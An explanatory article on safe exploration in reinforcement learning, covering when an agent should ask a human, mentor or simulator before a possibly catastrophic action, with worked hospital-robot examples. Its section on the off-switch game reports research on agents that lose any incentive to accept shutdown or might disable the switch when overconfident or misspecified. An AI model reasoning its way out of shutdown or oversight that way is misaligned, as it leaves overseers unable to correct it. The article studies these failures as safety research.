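# Asking a human or an oracle for rollouts before taking an action that may be unsafe

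## What is a rollout query, and why would an agent ask instead of trying?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over time, the agent shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. But some trials go so badly that no later trial can make up for them. Research on safe exploration looks for ways to avoid such trials, and one way is to have the agent ask before it acts. When the agent cannot tell whether an action is safe, it sends a request to a person or a simulator before deciding what to do.

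A robot that delivers parcels around a hospital might reach a ramp it has never used. The ramp may be a shortcut to the loading dock, but it may also be wet, in which case the robot could slide off the edge into a stairwell.

The robot's *state* is its situation at one moment, including where it stands, how much charge it has left, and what its cameras show. An *action* is something it can do next, such as going up the ramp or taking the long corridor. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The reward might be 1 for each time step in which deliveries run on schedule and 0 otherwise. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Together, the states, actions, rewards, and transition function form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The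 robot has not been given P, and it has never sampled what happens on the ramp.

A *rollout* is the sequence of states and actions that results when a policy runs for some number of steps, in the real environment or in a simulator. A *query* is one request by the agent for outside information, and the *oracle* is the human or machine that answers it, possibly incorrectly. An oracle that shows or performs the action it would take itself is a *mentor*. A rollout query is a request whose answer is either a rollout or a judgement of one. Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, studied the most literal version, in which the learner specifies a policy and receives a rollout of it from outside. Answering a query also uses resources, usually somebody's time. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) includes this in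 the problem: constructing rewards takes human labour, so the agent has to choose when to request one.

### Heaven or Hell

An agent may ask instead of trying because some errors cannot be undone. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use the word *catastrophe* for an error that later good behaviour cannot repair. Their standard example is a self-driving car that crashes. Software agents can make such errors too. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleted records, sent messages and committed financial transactions, and adds that an early irreversible step can narrow the corrections available later.

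Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small MDP called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent has two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent has no way to tell which is which. Hutter (2000) had already used a similar example in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

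Suppose the robot faces two unfamiliar ramps, left and right, and will run for T steps. In environment A, the left ramp gives a reward of 1 on every step and the right ramp gives 0. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. The robot can't switch ramps after choosing. It would collect a total of T if it knew which environment it was in, but it has to choose before seeing any evidence, and either ramp earns it nothing in one of the two environments.

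Choosing at random does not help the robot. If it goes left with probability p, it loses (1 − p)T on average in environment A and pT in environment B, and the larger of these is always at least T/2. This shortfall against a reference policy is called *regret*. The reference here is the best policy for the environment; in most work on mentors it is the mentor's policy. Learning theorists usually count a learner as successful when its regret is *sublinear*, which means it grows more slowly than T, so the loss per step falls towards zero. In Heaven or Hell the loss per step never falls. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a *trap* if reaching it forces regret to grow at least linearly. No algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid traps in an arbitrary environment.

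A cautious robot might refuse both ramps and stay where it is. Stopping is a *fallback action*, one that the designers know to be safe though it may be of little use. If standing still earns 0.1 per step, the robot earns 0.9T less than the policy that knew the way to Heaven. Caution alone therefore avoids the gamble but guarantees a loss that grows in proportion to T. Any unexplored action might be very good or disastrous, so the robot has reason both to try it and to avoid it. Without further assumptions or information, no learning algorithm can determine which it should do.

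### Exploring enough to be fatal

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) showed that even a weaker goal is dangerous. Under this goal, the agent doesn't have to do as well as a policy that chose the right ramp at the start. It only has to end up acting as well as possible from wherever it has landed.

The value of a policy is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value shrinks to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average gap to shrink to zero. Both standards are lenient. A robot lying broken in the stairwell meets them, since no policy would do any better from there.

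The central step is Cohen and colleagues' "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will try every computable way of behaving for the next m steps, and will carry each one out in full infinitely often.

The proof assumes that the agent, here a robot, is optimal in every computable environment. Suppose the robot has driven at full speed at the edge of the ramp seven times and will never do it again. A second computable environment matches the real one exactly, except that the eighth attempt gives maximal reward forever. Everything the robot has seen fits both environments equally well, so it behaves the same in both. It therefore never makes the eighth attempt in the second environment and is not optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. So the robot must make the eighth attempt, and by the same reasoning the ninth,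 and so on without end.

If a course of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, and the opportunity to take it keeps coming back, the chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. With ε at one per cent, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than one per cent. Otherwise, the opportunity eventually stops coming back, and after some point no recognisable situation gives the agent even an ε chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world that could not destroy itself would have lost much of its capacity. The theorem assumes "No Heaven", which means that rewards in the true environment do not stay near the maximum forever. If they did, the agent would have no large gain left to pursue.

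The result gives the owner of a delivery robot limited reason to worry, because it covers agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and it doesn't predict when the fatal attempt will happen. No sensible engineer would build a robot that seriously considers whether its eighth plunge might lead to paradise. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He thought it unlikely and never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

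An agent can reason as he did by assigning probabilities to the possibilities and exploring only while the expected gain is positive. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a familiar option gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while an unfamiliar one gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming and 1/4 to its having come already. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. One early try is worth 0.5875 in expectation, against 0.5 for never trying, so exploring makes sense at first. But if the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103. A further try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops exploring.

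That seems sensible, and it is why the theorem does not imply that every learning agent will be destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem rules out guaranteeing both that an agent will eventually act optimally in every environment and that it will stay intact and capable. The Bayesian agent has neither guarantee. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) points out that the agent's prior beliefs determine whether it avoids traps or heads into them. For a robot between two ramps with even odds on each, the calculation favors neither ramp.

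### Ways out, and what each one assumes

Theorists have mostly avoided the Heaven or Hell problem by making assumptions that rule it out. The most common is that someone can *reset* the agent to the start after each attempt. This is reasonable for a video game or a simulated robot, but it assumes that the reset undoes any damage, which is false if a real robot has fallen down a stairwell onto a nurse.

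A similar approach is to assume that the environment is *ergodic* or *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other state and so can recover from any error. Some researchers instead allow traps that the agent can't escape, but compare the agent only with what was still possible after its mistake. An agent stuck in a trap where all actions are equally bad then gets a perfect score. Plaut and colleagues object that this is the wrong way to score agents in a domain where crashes happen, and their objection seems right.

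Designers can instead give the agent prior knowledge, either a list of the actions that cause catastrophe or a policy they know to be safe, and let it learn within those limits. This assumes that somebody has already worked out where the dangers are, which may well be true for the hospital's corridors but not for a ramp that nobody thought about.

If the robot can ask for help, its designers don't have to foresee the ramp, but someone who can give good advice has to be reachable when the robot gets there. The agent then usually tries to match its mentor rather than the best conceivable policy. This more modest goal lets Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent approaches its mentor's performance while asking less and less often, provided that what it learns in one state carries over to similar states.

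### Five things an agent can ask for

An agent can ask for help in different ways, which vary in what the agent learns and what has to happen before it gets an answer. The table lists five kinds of request for the robot at the ramp.

| Query | What the robot requests | What it receives | Does anyone really perform the doubtful action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label for a proposed action | A verdict on going up the ramp | Yes or no | Only if the verdict is yes |
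| Mentor's choice of action | The mentor's next move from here | One action | Only if the mentor would choose it |
| Mentor in control for several steps | That the mentor drive for a while | A real rollout of the mentor's policy | Only if the mentor goes up the ramp |
| Human judgement of a simulated rollout | A score for an imagined trip up the ramp | A rating or label | No; it happens in simulation |
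| Simulator's report of the outcome | A prediction of what follows | Predicted states, perhaps rewards | No; it happens in simulation |

The most familiar arrangement is for a human to label a proposed action as safe or unsafe. Ebtekar and Cohen describe an early example, Human Intervention RL, which Saunders and colleagues presented in 2018. A human overseer blocks catastrophic actions until a second AI system, trained on those interventions, can take over. This disturbs the agent very little, because any action the overseer allows goes ahead as planned, but the overseer must be able to recognise danger on sight.

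A mentor can know less than an overseer who blocks risky actions, because the mentor only has to know one decent action and doesn't have to judge the alternatives. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent decides at every step whether to query, and if it does, it sees the mentor's action for the current state before choosing its own. Cohen and colleagues think this difference matters a good deal in complicated environments. A person may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions because it is elaborate and strange, yet fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. They concede that blocking is the better method if the overseer can be relied on to spot risky actions.

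Handing over control for several steps keeps this advantage and also shows the robot where the mentor's route leads, not just which way the mentor turns first. This helps because some choices only make sense once the robot sees what happens ten steps later. But the mentor is now acting in the real hospital, so the mentor's mistakes have real consequences.

A mentor's choices don't show what would happen if the robot did something else, though. If the mentor always takes the long corridor, the robot learns that the corridor is acceptable but learns nothing about the ramp, which may be an excellent shortcut. A simulated rollout can test the ramp itself. In ReQueST, for instance, a person judges imagined behaviour before the agent does anything. The simulator may also report the outcome directly, with no human involved. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that defends computer networks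 and runs each proposed containment command in a copy of the network first. This is meant to catch mistakes such as cutting off the only working DNS server, the machine that turns site names into network addresses.

A simulated rollout shows what happens on the simulator's ramp, which may differ from the real one. When the simulator is a model trained on past data, its errors accumulate from step to step. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this accumulation a key bottleneck of current methods that learn from such rollouts. A model trained only on dry floors may show the robot climbing smoothly to the top even if the real ramp is wet. A human asked to judge the rollout can say whether the outcome shown is acceptable, but sees only what the model predicts.

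### Simulation and oversight in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of practical research problems in machine learning, already discussed much of this in its section on safe exploration. It illustrates the problem with someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Engineers at the time usually hard-coded systems to avoid known dangers. For example, a robot helicopter would override its learned policy and gain altitude when it was near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them.

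The survey's list of alternatives includes simulated exploration and human oversight. The more an agent explores in simulation, the fewer chances it has to cause a real catastrophe. According to the survey, some real-world exploration will probably always be needed, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. It suggests that agents learn about danger in simulation and then act more conservatively in the real world.

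The survey is less optimistic about human oversight. The agent may need to check too many actions for a person to keep up with, or need answers faster than a person can judge. For example, a robot that makes ten decisions a second and asks about one per cent of them sends a query every ten seconds, or 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. The survey draws two research problems from these limits. The agent must learn to judge which actions are risky enough to check, and it needs something safe to do while it waits. A robot at the foot of a ramp can stand still, but a car in motorway traffic can't safely stop.

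*SENTINEL-RL* lets the agent take reversible countermeasures, such as isolating an email, without asking, but requires explicit human authorisation for irreversible ones, such as wiping data. This rule is workable when designers can list the irreversible commands in advance. They cannot list an unfamiliar ramp in advance, so a robot that meets one needs another way to decide whether to ask.

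## When is an answer worth its cost, and how many rollouts does one decision need?

A robot at an unfamiliar ramp can decide whether to ask by working out what an answer would be worth. The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after an answer rather than before it. An answer that couldn't change what the robot does has no value. The *asking rule* is the test an agent applies at each step to choose between querying and acting alone. Here, the robot should ask if the value of the information exceeds the cost of the query.

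Suppose going up the ramp gives a robot a reward of 10 if the ramp is safe and −1000 if it isn't. The fallback, a long corridor, gives 1. The robot estimates a 2 per cent chance that the ramp is unsafe, so the expected reward for going up is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1000 = −10.2. If the robot can't ask anyone, it takes the corridor and gets 1. If it can ask a porter who always knows whether the ramp is safe, it gets 10 in the 98 per cent of cases where the porter approves the ramp and 1 in the rest, an average of 9.82. The porter's answer is therefore worth 9.82 − 1 = 8.82.

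| Chance of danger | Best choice without asking | Average payoff without asking | Average payoff with a perfect answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Ramp | 9.90 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | Ramp | 8.99 | 9.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.89% (9/1010) | Either | 1.00 | 9.92 | 8.92 |
| 2% | Corridor | 1.00 | 9.82 | 8.82 |
| 50% | Corridor | 1.00 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| 90% | Corridor | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.90 |

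The answer is worth the most, about 8.92, when the robot is indifferent between the ramp and the corridor. If p is the chance of danger, this happens when 10 − 1010p = 1, or p = 9/1010. Below this point the robot would take the ramp without asking, so the answer helps only by preventing a disaster and is worth 1001p. Above it the robot would take the corridor without asking, so the answer helps only by showing that the ramp is safe and is worth 9(1 − p). A robot that is 90 per cent sure the ramp is deadly therefore has little reason to ask. If a query reduces the reward by 2, the robot should ask when it puts the chance of danger between about 0.2 and 78 per cent.

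If the porter misses 20 per cent of dangers but never raises a false alarm, the value of the answer falls to 4.82. If the porter misses half of all dangers, the value falls to zero, because the porter's approval would lower the chance of danger only from 2 per cent to about 1.01 per cent. That is still too high for the ramp, so the robot would take the corridor whatever the porter said. False alarms matter much less here. If the porter catches every danger but also calls 20 per cent of safe ramps dangerous, the answer is still worth 7.06, because a false alarm only means that the robot gets 1 instead of 10.

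### One rollout or thirty thousand

In this example the ramp is either safe or dangerous, and the robot doesn't know which. One accurate rollout may settle a question like that. If a simulator has the true state of the floor and shows the robot sliding off the edge, nobody needs to run it again.

Other actions fail by chance. A robot might climb the same dry ramp a thousand times and slip three times because a wheel catches a join at a bad angle. One successful rollout is then very weak evidence that the action is safe, since even a robot that fails 2 per cent of the time usually gets to the top.

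For this kind of action, let p be the chance that a rollout contains a failure at any step. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) defines a policy's safety as the probability that an entire trajectory of K steps is safe, so p is one minus that probability. p depends heavily on the rollout's length. If a trip has 100 steps, with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of slipping at each, p is about 1 per cent, which is too high for this ramp.

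If rollouts are independent, the chance that n of them in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. Suppose the robot's owner wants to rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95 per cent confidence. The run of clean rollouts must then be long enough that such a failure rate would produce it at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p this is roughly 3/p. Ruling out the break-even rate of 9/1010 takes about 335 clean rollouts. If the crash were bad enough that the owner wanted to rule out a rate of 0.0001, it would take about 30,000. A simulator may run that many overnight, but that is too many for a porter to watch.

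A robot that only maximizes average payoff can act sooner. Suppose it starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n rollouts without a failure, its estimate of the failure rate is 1/(n + 2), which first drops below 9/1010 at n = 111. The true rate could still be higher, so an owner who can't accept a single crash would probably want more rollouts.

The bound also assumes that the owner counts every rollout. If one fails, the owner needs about 530 in total, rather than 335, to support the same claim. Discarding the failed batch and starting again invalidates the bound. A robot that fails at exactly the break-even rate has a 5 per cent chance of completing each batch with no failures, so an owner who tries 20 batches will probably get one.

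Dependence between rollouts can be a bigger problem than any of the above. A learned simulator trained only on dry floors will repeat the error from its first rollout in its thousandth. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the ramp is deadly in some way the simulator can't show. Its estimate of the danger will never drop below 1 per cent, however many clean rollouts it sees, so it should never take the ramp on that simulator's evidence alone. People can repeat their errors too. Asking the porter twice would cut the 20 per cent of misses to 4 per cent and raise the value of the answers from 4.82 to 8.02 if the misses were independent, but the second query adds nothing if the porter makes the same mistake both times.

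Testers can also choose rollouts to look for failure instead of drawing them at random, and ReQueST likewise picks which simulated behaviour to show a person. This is a good way to find out whether the robot can fail, but the share of failures among these rollouts no longer estimates how often it will fail in ordinary use. If the ramp is dangerous only when wet, and testers make it wet 20 times as often as it really is, about 1,500 clean rollouts provide as much evidence of safety as 30,000 random ones. This holds only if testers are right that the danger comes from water and right about how often the ramp is wet. If they search for failures without knowing how their search changes the odds, the formula doesn't apply, and the reassurance from a clean result depends on how thorough the search was.

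### Paying to see the reward

A perfect answer on the first day is worth 8.82 if the robot makes only one trip, but 882 if it will pass the ramp 100 times and the ramp's safety never changes. A robot that counts only today's trip would therefore not give up 50 for the answer, even if it had 100 trips to make.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies this kind of choice. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to pay a fixed cost c to observe the reward, which counts towards its total even if it doesn't look. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, by Sebastian Schulze and Owain Evans, gives the example of a medical trial in which the two treatments are cheap but having doctors evaluate each additional patient costs £5,000. After 200 patients the difference between the treatments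 is tiny, and at some point another evaluation isn't worth the money.

Krueger and colleagues began with bandits, problems where the agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards. They showed that the best strategy is to query for some number of steps and then stop for good. An agent that declines to query learns nothing, so if querying wasn't worthwhile at that step, it can't be worthwhile at the next one, when there is less time left to use the answer.

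Deciding when to stop asking is hard. A short-sighted agent considers only whether the next observation is worth its cost. It usually isn't, because one observation rarely changes which option looks best, so the agent stops too early. For example, one answer from the porter who misses half of all dangers is worth nothing, because the robot would take the corridor whatever the answer was. But if the porter's errors are independent, two approvals in a row lower the probability of danger to about 0.5 per cent, which is low enough for the robot to take the ramp, and the pair of answers is worth about 3.8. If each query costs 1, asking twice would leave the robot better off, but a robot that values queries one at a time never makes the first.

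Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule in which the agent plans further ahead. It estimates how many queries in a row it would need to change its mind about which option is best, and multiplies that number by the query cost c. It keeps querying only while the total is below some multiple of the loss it expects from committing to its current favourite. In their bandit experiments the rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it was more robust to changes in the query cost.

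Learning is also slower in the worst case when every observation deducts a fixed amount c from the reward. Suppose two options differ by d in average reward. Telling them apart takes roughly 1/d² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each observation of the worse option loses only d, so the total loss from learning is about 1/d. With the fixed deduction, it is about c/d². An agent that never learns the difference loses up to nd over n steps. Balancing these losses gives a worst-case regret that grows as n^(1/2) in the ordinary problem and n^(2/3) with the deduction, both of which are sublinear. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 against 10,000.

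Several standard methods of exploration fail completely here. Optimistic agents act as though uncertain rewards were high. Agents that use Thompson sampling draw one plausible environment at random and plan as though it were the real one. Both kinds of agent plan in an environment they treat as known, where asking to observe a reward would lower their return and tell them nothing new, so they never ask and the rewards stay unknown.

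Schulze and Evans instead used tree search, which simulates possible futures before each choice. An existing algorithm, BAMCP, should find the best policy given unlimited simulations, but it hardly ever queried. Querying looks worthwhile only if the simulated agent then uses what it learns, and BAMCP's mostly didn't. Schulze and Evans built a version, BAMCP++, whose agent does learn during the simulation. They tested both on a bandit with two options, one that gave a reward 20 per cent of the time and one that did so 80 per cent of the time, and deducted 0.5 from the score for each query. With more than about 15 trials, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible score minus the deduction for three queries, while BAMCP did little better than chance.

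They also looked at which rewards are worth seeing. In chess, every game includes the starting position, so learning its value can't improve anyone's play. In a maze called Late Fork, the agent likewise can't avoid any step before the fork, and BAMCP++ correctly asked only at the fork. On 25 random environments it averaged 60.2, against 55.7 for a simple rule that queried each action the first N times it came up. But on the largest maze, the simple rule scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ only 32.9, because the number of simulations had not grown with the problem. Later, *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) applied the penalty to observing the agent's next state instead of its reward.

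None of this makes an agent safe by itself. An active reinforcement learner performs the action first and then uses a query to find out how it went, which is too late to prevent harm such as a robot falling down a stairwell. Krueger and colleagues noted that an agent whose description of the world contains everything important could ask a person about actions it hasn't taken, but they left that case for future work.

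### Which side effects to ask about

An agent may have many questions it could ask before it acts. A housekeeping robot told to turn off a switch might dirty a carpet, move a box or leave a door open on the way, and its owner won't have said which of these are acceptable. Asking about all of them would be too much for the owner. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) tries to minimize the expected number of questions needed to either find an acceptable way to reach the goal or prove that none exists.

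They sort the features of the environment into those the robot may change, those it must leave alone and those it doesn't know about. The robot never changes an unknown feature without permission. Their approach works well on a small example, adapted here to the hospital. The delivery robot has two routes to the loading dock, and both require opening a fire door. One route then requires moving a linen trolley, and the other requires rolling over a freshly waxed floor. The robot estimates a 50 per cent chance that it is allowed to open the door and a 60 per cent chance for each of the other two actions.

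Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for asking about the trolley first, even though the trolley is more likely to be permitted. Half the time the door is off limits, and the robot can stop after one question because neither route works. Otherwise it asks about the trolley, and asks about the floor only if the trolley is off limits. The average is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

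To find good questions in larger problems, Zhang and colleagues keep two lists. The first contains the set of features that each useful route would change. If every set in this list includes a forbidden feature, that proves no route is safe. The second contains the smallest sets of features that would block every route if all the features in the set were forbidden. If every set in this list includes a permitted feature, that proves a safe route exists. In the hospital example, the second list contains two sets, one with only the door and one with the trolley and the floor. The robot scores each question by how far it is expected to advance both proofs. The door scores 0.75 and the other two features score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about the door.

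This score can still lead the robot to ask the wrong question first. If permission is 90 per cent likely for the door but only 10 per cent likely for the trolley and the floor, the robot should try to prove that no route is safe. Starting with the door then takes 2.71 questions on average, against 2.09 for starting with the trolley. A method that also estimates how likely a safe route is gets this case right, but it takes more computation. In simulated rooms with up to 14 carpets, both methods asked nearly as few questions as the exact solution, which needed about 41 seconds of computation per question in the largest rooms. Both methods assume that the owner's answers are correct and that permission for one feature implies nothing about another.

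Often the robot already knows one safe route and wants a better one. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers a robot that may interrupt its owner once to ask which of k features it may change. The robot first discards every feature that it wouldn't want to change under any set of answers, such as a box in a corner that no good route passes. From the remaining features, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by asking that question instead of another of the same size.

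For instance, suppose the robot knows a safe corridor, and three shortcuts would save it 10, 8 and 3 minutes. Each shortcut changes one feature that the robot doesn't know whether it may change. If the robot can ask about only one, it should ask about the 10-minute shortcut. The worst outcome is then that this shortcut is forbidden while the 8-minute one was allowed, for a regret of 8 minutes. Asking about either of the others risks a regret of 10 minutes. With two questions, the robot should ask about the two largest savings, and it then risks losing only 3 minutes. The robot doesn't need to know how likely permission is, which is useful in a new building, but the method can protect it against cases that hardly ever occur.

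Choosing the wrong question doesn't make this robot less safe. As Zhang and colleagues point out, its safety depends on the policy it finally carries out, which changes only permitted features. A crude approximation may waste the owner's time on a useless question, but the robot still won't move the box. In contrast, a robot that relies on the value of information goes up the ramp without asking if it underestimates the danger.

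Questions about features also require the owner to understand the robot's list of features, and some people will find it easier to compare behaviour. *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) converts questions about whole policies into questions about which of several trajectories the operator prefers.

### Testing the ground next to the doubtful spot

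The robot can sometimes learn whether a doubtful action is safe without asking anyone. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, a module that checks the actions an ordinary learning algorithm suggests before they are carried out. When the algorithm suggests an action of uncertain safety, GoOSE tests nearby actions already known to be safe until it can either approve the uncertain action or rule it out.

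This works only if safety changes gradually. Suppose the robot has taken a measurement and is confident that the slope at that spot is at least 6 degrees below the limit. If the slope can't change by more than 2 degrees per metre, then everywhere within 3 metres is safe too. The robot can drive to the edge of that area, measure again and extend it. GoOSE does this with a statistical model that gives upper and lower bounds on the safety margin at every point. It acts only where the lower bound is safe and the robot can get back. It drops a suggestion when, even at the upper bound, there is no safe way to reach it.

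Earlier methods mapped the whole boundary of the safe region, including parts irrelevant to the task. GoOSE takes measurements only where they might help the robot reach its goal. In simulations of a Mars rover on real terrain maps, it needed 30 per cent as many measurements as an earlier method to find a first safe path. Turchetta and colleagues proved that with high probability GoOSE never takes an unsafe action if it starts from a set of safe actions and the limit on how fast safety changes is correct. Their experiments departed from the proof by using narrower error margins than it requires and by replacing that limit with the statistical model's own bounds, because the limit is hard to know in practice.

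GoOSE would let the porter get on with other work while the hospital robot explores. But it is a poor fit for a stairwell, where a small step changes safety a great deal. It also can't help with the two ramps in Heaven or Hell, where the robot has nothing safe and similar to test first. A person who has seen the stairs can answer without going near them.

### An agent that is sure of itself has no reason to ask

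All of these calculations depend on the agent's uncertainty. The value of the porter's answer falls to zero as the robot's estimate of the danger approaches 0 or 100 per cent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same logic to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off.

Their robot has three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot wants whatever is good for the person but is unsure how good its plan is, and the person stops the plan exactly when it is harmful. Then waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or harmful. The gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit from good plans and the expected harm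 from bad ones. To apply this to the ramp, we subtract the corridor's payoff of 1 from every payoff, so the ramp pays 9 or −1001. The expected benefit is 0.98 × 9 = 8.82 and the expected harm is 0.02 × 1001 = 20.02. The gain is therefore 8.82, the same as the value of the porter's answer.

Now suppose the robot is certain the ramp is safe. It expects the porter to approve, so it gains nothing by asking. If it thinks the porter wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the time, it expects to lose 0.09 by asking, so it prefers to go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot is certain of a person's preferences, waiting is optimal only if the person never errs. They don't think going ahead is always a fault, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. In general, the incentive to wait grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks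 as the person becomes less reliable.

But the robot may be certain and wrong. Suppose the danger is really 2 per cent but the robot puts it at 0.001 per cent. It values the porter's answer at about 0.01, so it won't ask even if asking costs only 0.1. It goes up the ramp and does 20.02 worse on average than if it had asked for free. The rule fails worst when the robot most needs it, and the robot can't detect the error from its own estimate.

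Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes this objection formally. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game, models a robot that pursues a person's goals while learning what they are. Carey constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the robot's model of possible goals removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. An agent that simply has the wrong goal is a harder case, because it learns from a person's objection only about preferences it doesn't share. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a "no-go" result for simple reward maximisers. In its setting, some catastrophic states earn the agent a positive reward, while shutting down earns it nothing from then on. Such an agent could know that people hate the outcome and still have no reason to ask.

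Defenders of the off-switch argument concede much of this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't be much use, so they ask designers to give the agent an accurate level of uncertainty. They also acknowledge that an agent with other ways to learn about its goals might disable the switch, use those instead, and then decide for itself. *Human Control* (2023) responds with conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down when it should. Among other things, the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know everything the person has observed. These conditions make the argument precise, but designers can't easily guarantee them in a hospital.

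Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify than on an entire model of what people might want. The side-effect robots of Zhang, Durfee and Singh already work a little like this. They aren't allowed to change an unknown feature without permission, even if they are 99.99 per cent sure that the owner wouldn't mind, so misplaced confidence affects only the order of their questions. Designers still have to make sure that the robot correctly recognises what its actions will change. The owner will also have to answer some questions about carpets that nobody cares about, but that seems reasonable when the alternative is trusting the robot's confidence.

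## How can a human judge simulated behaviour before the agent acts?

If a robot can produce a video of a trip up a ramp before making it, a porter can watch and point out the unsafe parts without understanding the robot's list of features. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a method called ReQueST. The agent starts without knowing how its environment works, what its user wants or which states are unsafe. The user can recognise good and unsafe states but has limited time to answer queries.

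The user's answers train a *reward model*, which scores how good or unsafe a behaviour is. The agent later uses those scores to choose its actions, so the user isn't approving or rejecting one particular action.

### From recordings to a plan

ReQueST starts from recordings of the real environment. The basic version collects them by letting a policy act at random, with no user watching. ReQueST then uses the recordings to train a *learned simulator*, a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The simulator also gives any trajectory τ a likelihood p(τ), the probability of its first state times the probability of each transition after that. A trajectory in which the robot drives through a wall would get a likelihood close to zero.

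A computer then constructs a trajectory to show the user. It could run the simulator and show whatever happened, but most of those videos would teach the reward model very little. Instead it adjusts the states and actions until they maximise

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here J(τ) measures how useful the user's labels on the trajectory are expected to be, log p(τ) measures how realistic the trajectory is, and λ sets the weight on realism. The user watches the resulting trajectory and labels each transition as good, neutral or unsafe.

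Next, the designers refit the reward model on all the labels so far. It consists of four neural networks that learn from the same labels but start from different random weights. Each network estimates how likely each label is. The reward model averages the estimates and multiplies them by a fixed reward for each label.

The user decides which transitions are unsafe, but the designers fix the reward for each label, which affects how much risk the agent will accept. In one experiment, a good transition was worth 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. A step that is either good or unsafe then has a negative expected reward if the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 1/11. In another experiment, the values were 10, 0 and −1, to stop a simulated car from driving too timidly. The same kind of step then had a positive expected reward as long as the chance of leaving the road was below 10/11.

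The cycle of searching, labelling and refitting repeats until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. The agent starts acting only after that. In each real state, it uses the simulator and the reward model to find the sequence of actions with the best predicted score, takes the first action and plans again.

### Four kinds of video

Ideally, J would be the value of information, but calculating that would require knowing how well the agent would do after each possible answer, in an environment it hasn't seen yet. Reddy and colleagues therefore run four separate searches, each with a simpler J. The table shows what each search produced in Car Racing, a video game where the goal is to drive over as much new road as possible without going onto the grass.

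| What the search looks for | What the user sees in Car Racing | What the labels are for |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the four networks | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down | Settling unclear cases |
| High predicted reward | The car follows the road round a bend | Catching bad behaviour that scores well |
| Low predicted reward | The car leaves the road as fast as it can | Supplying examples of danger |
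| Difference from all labelled trajectories | The car stays still | Covering behaviour that nobody has judged |

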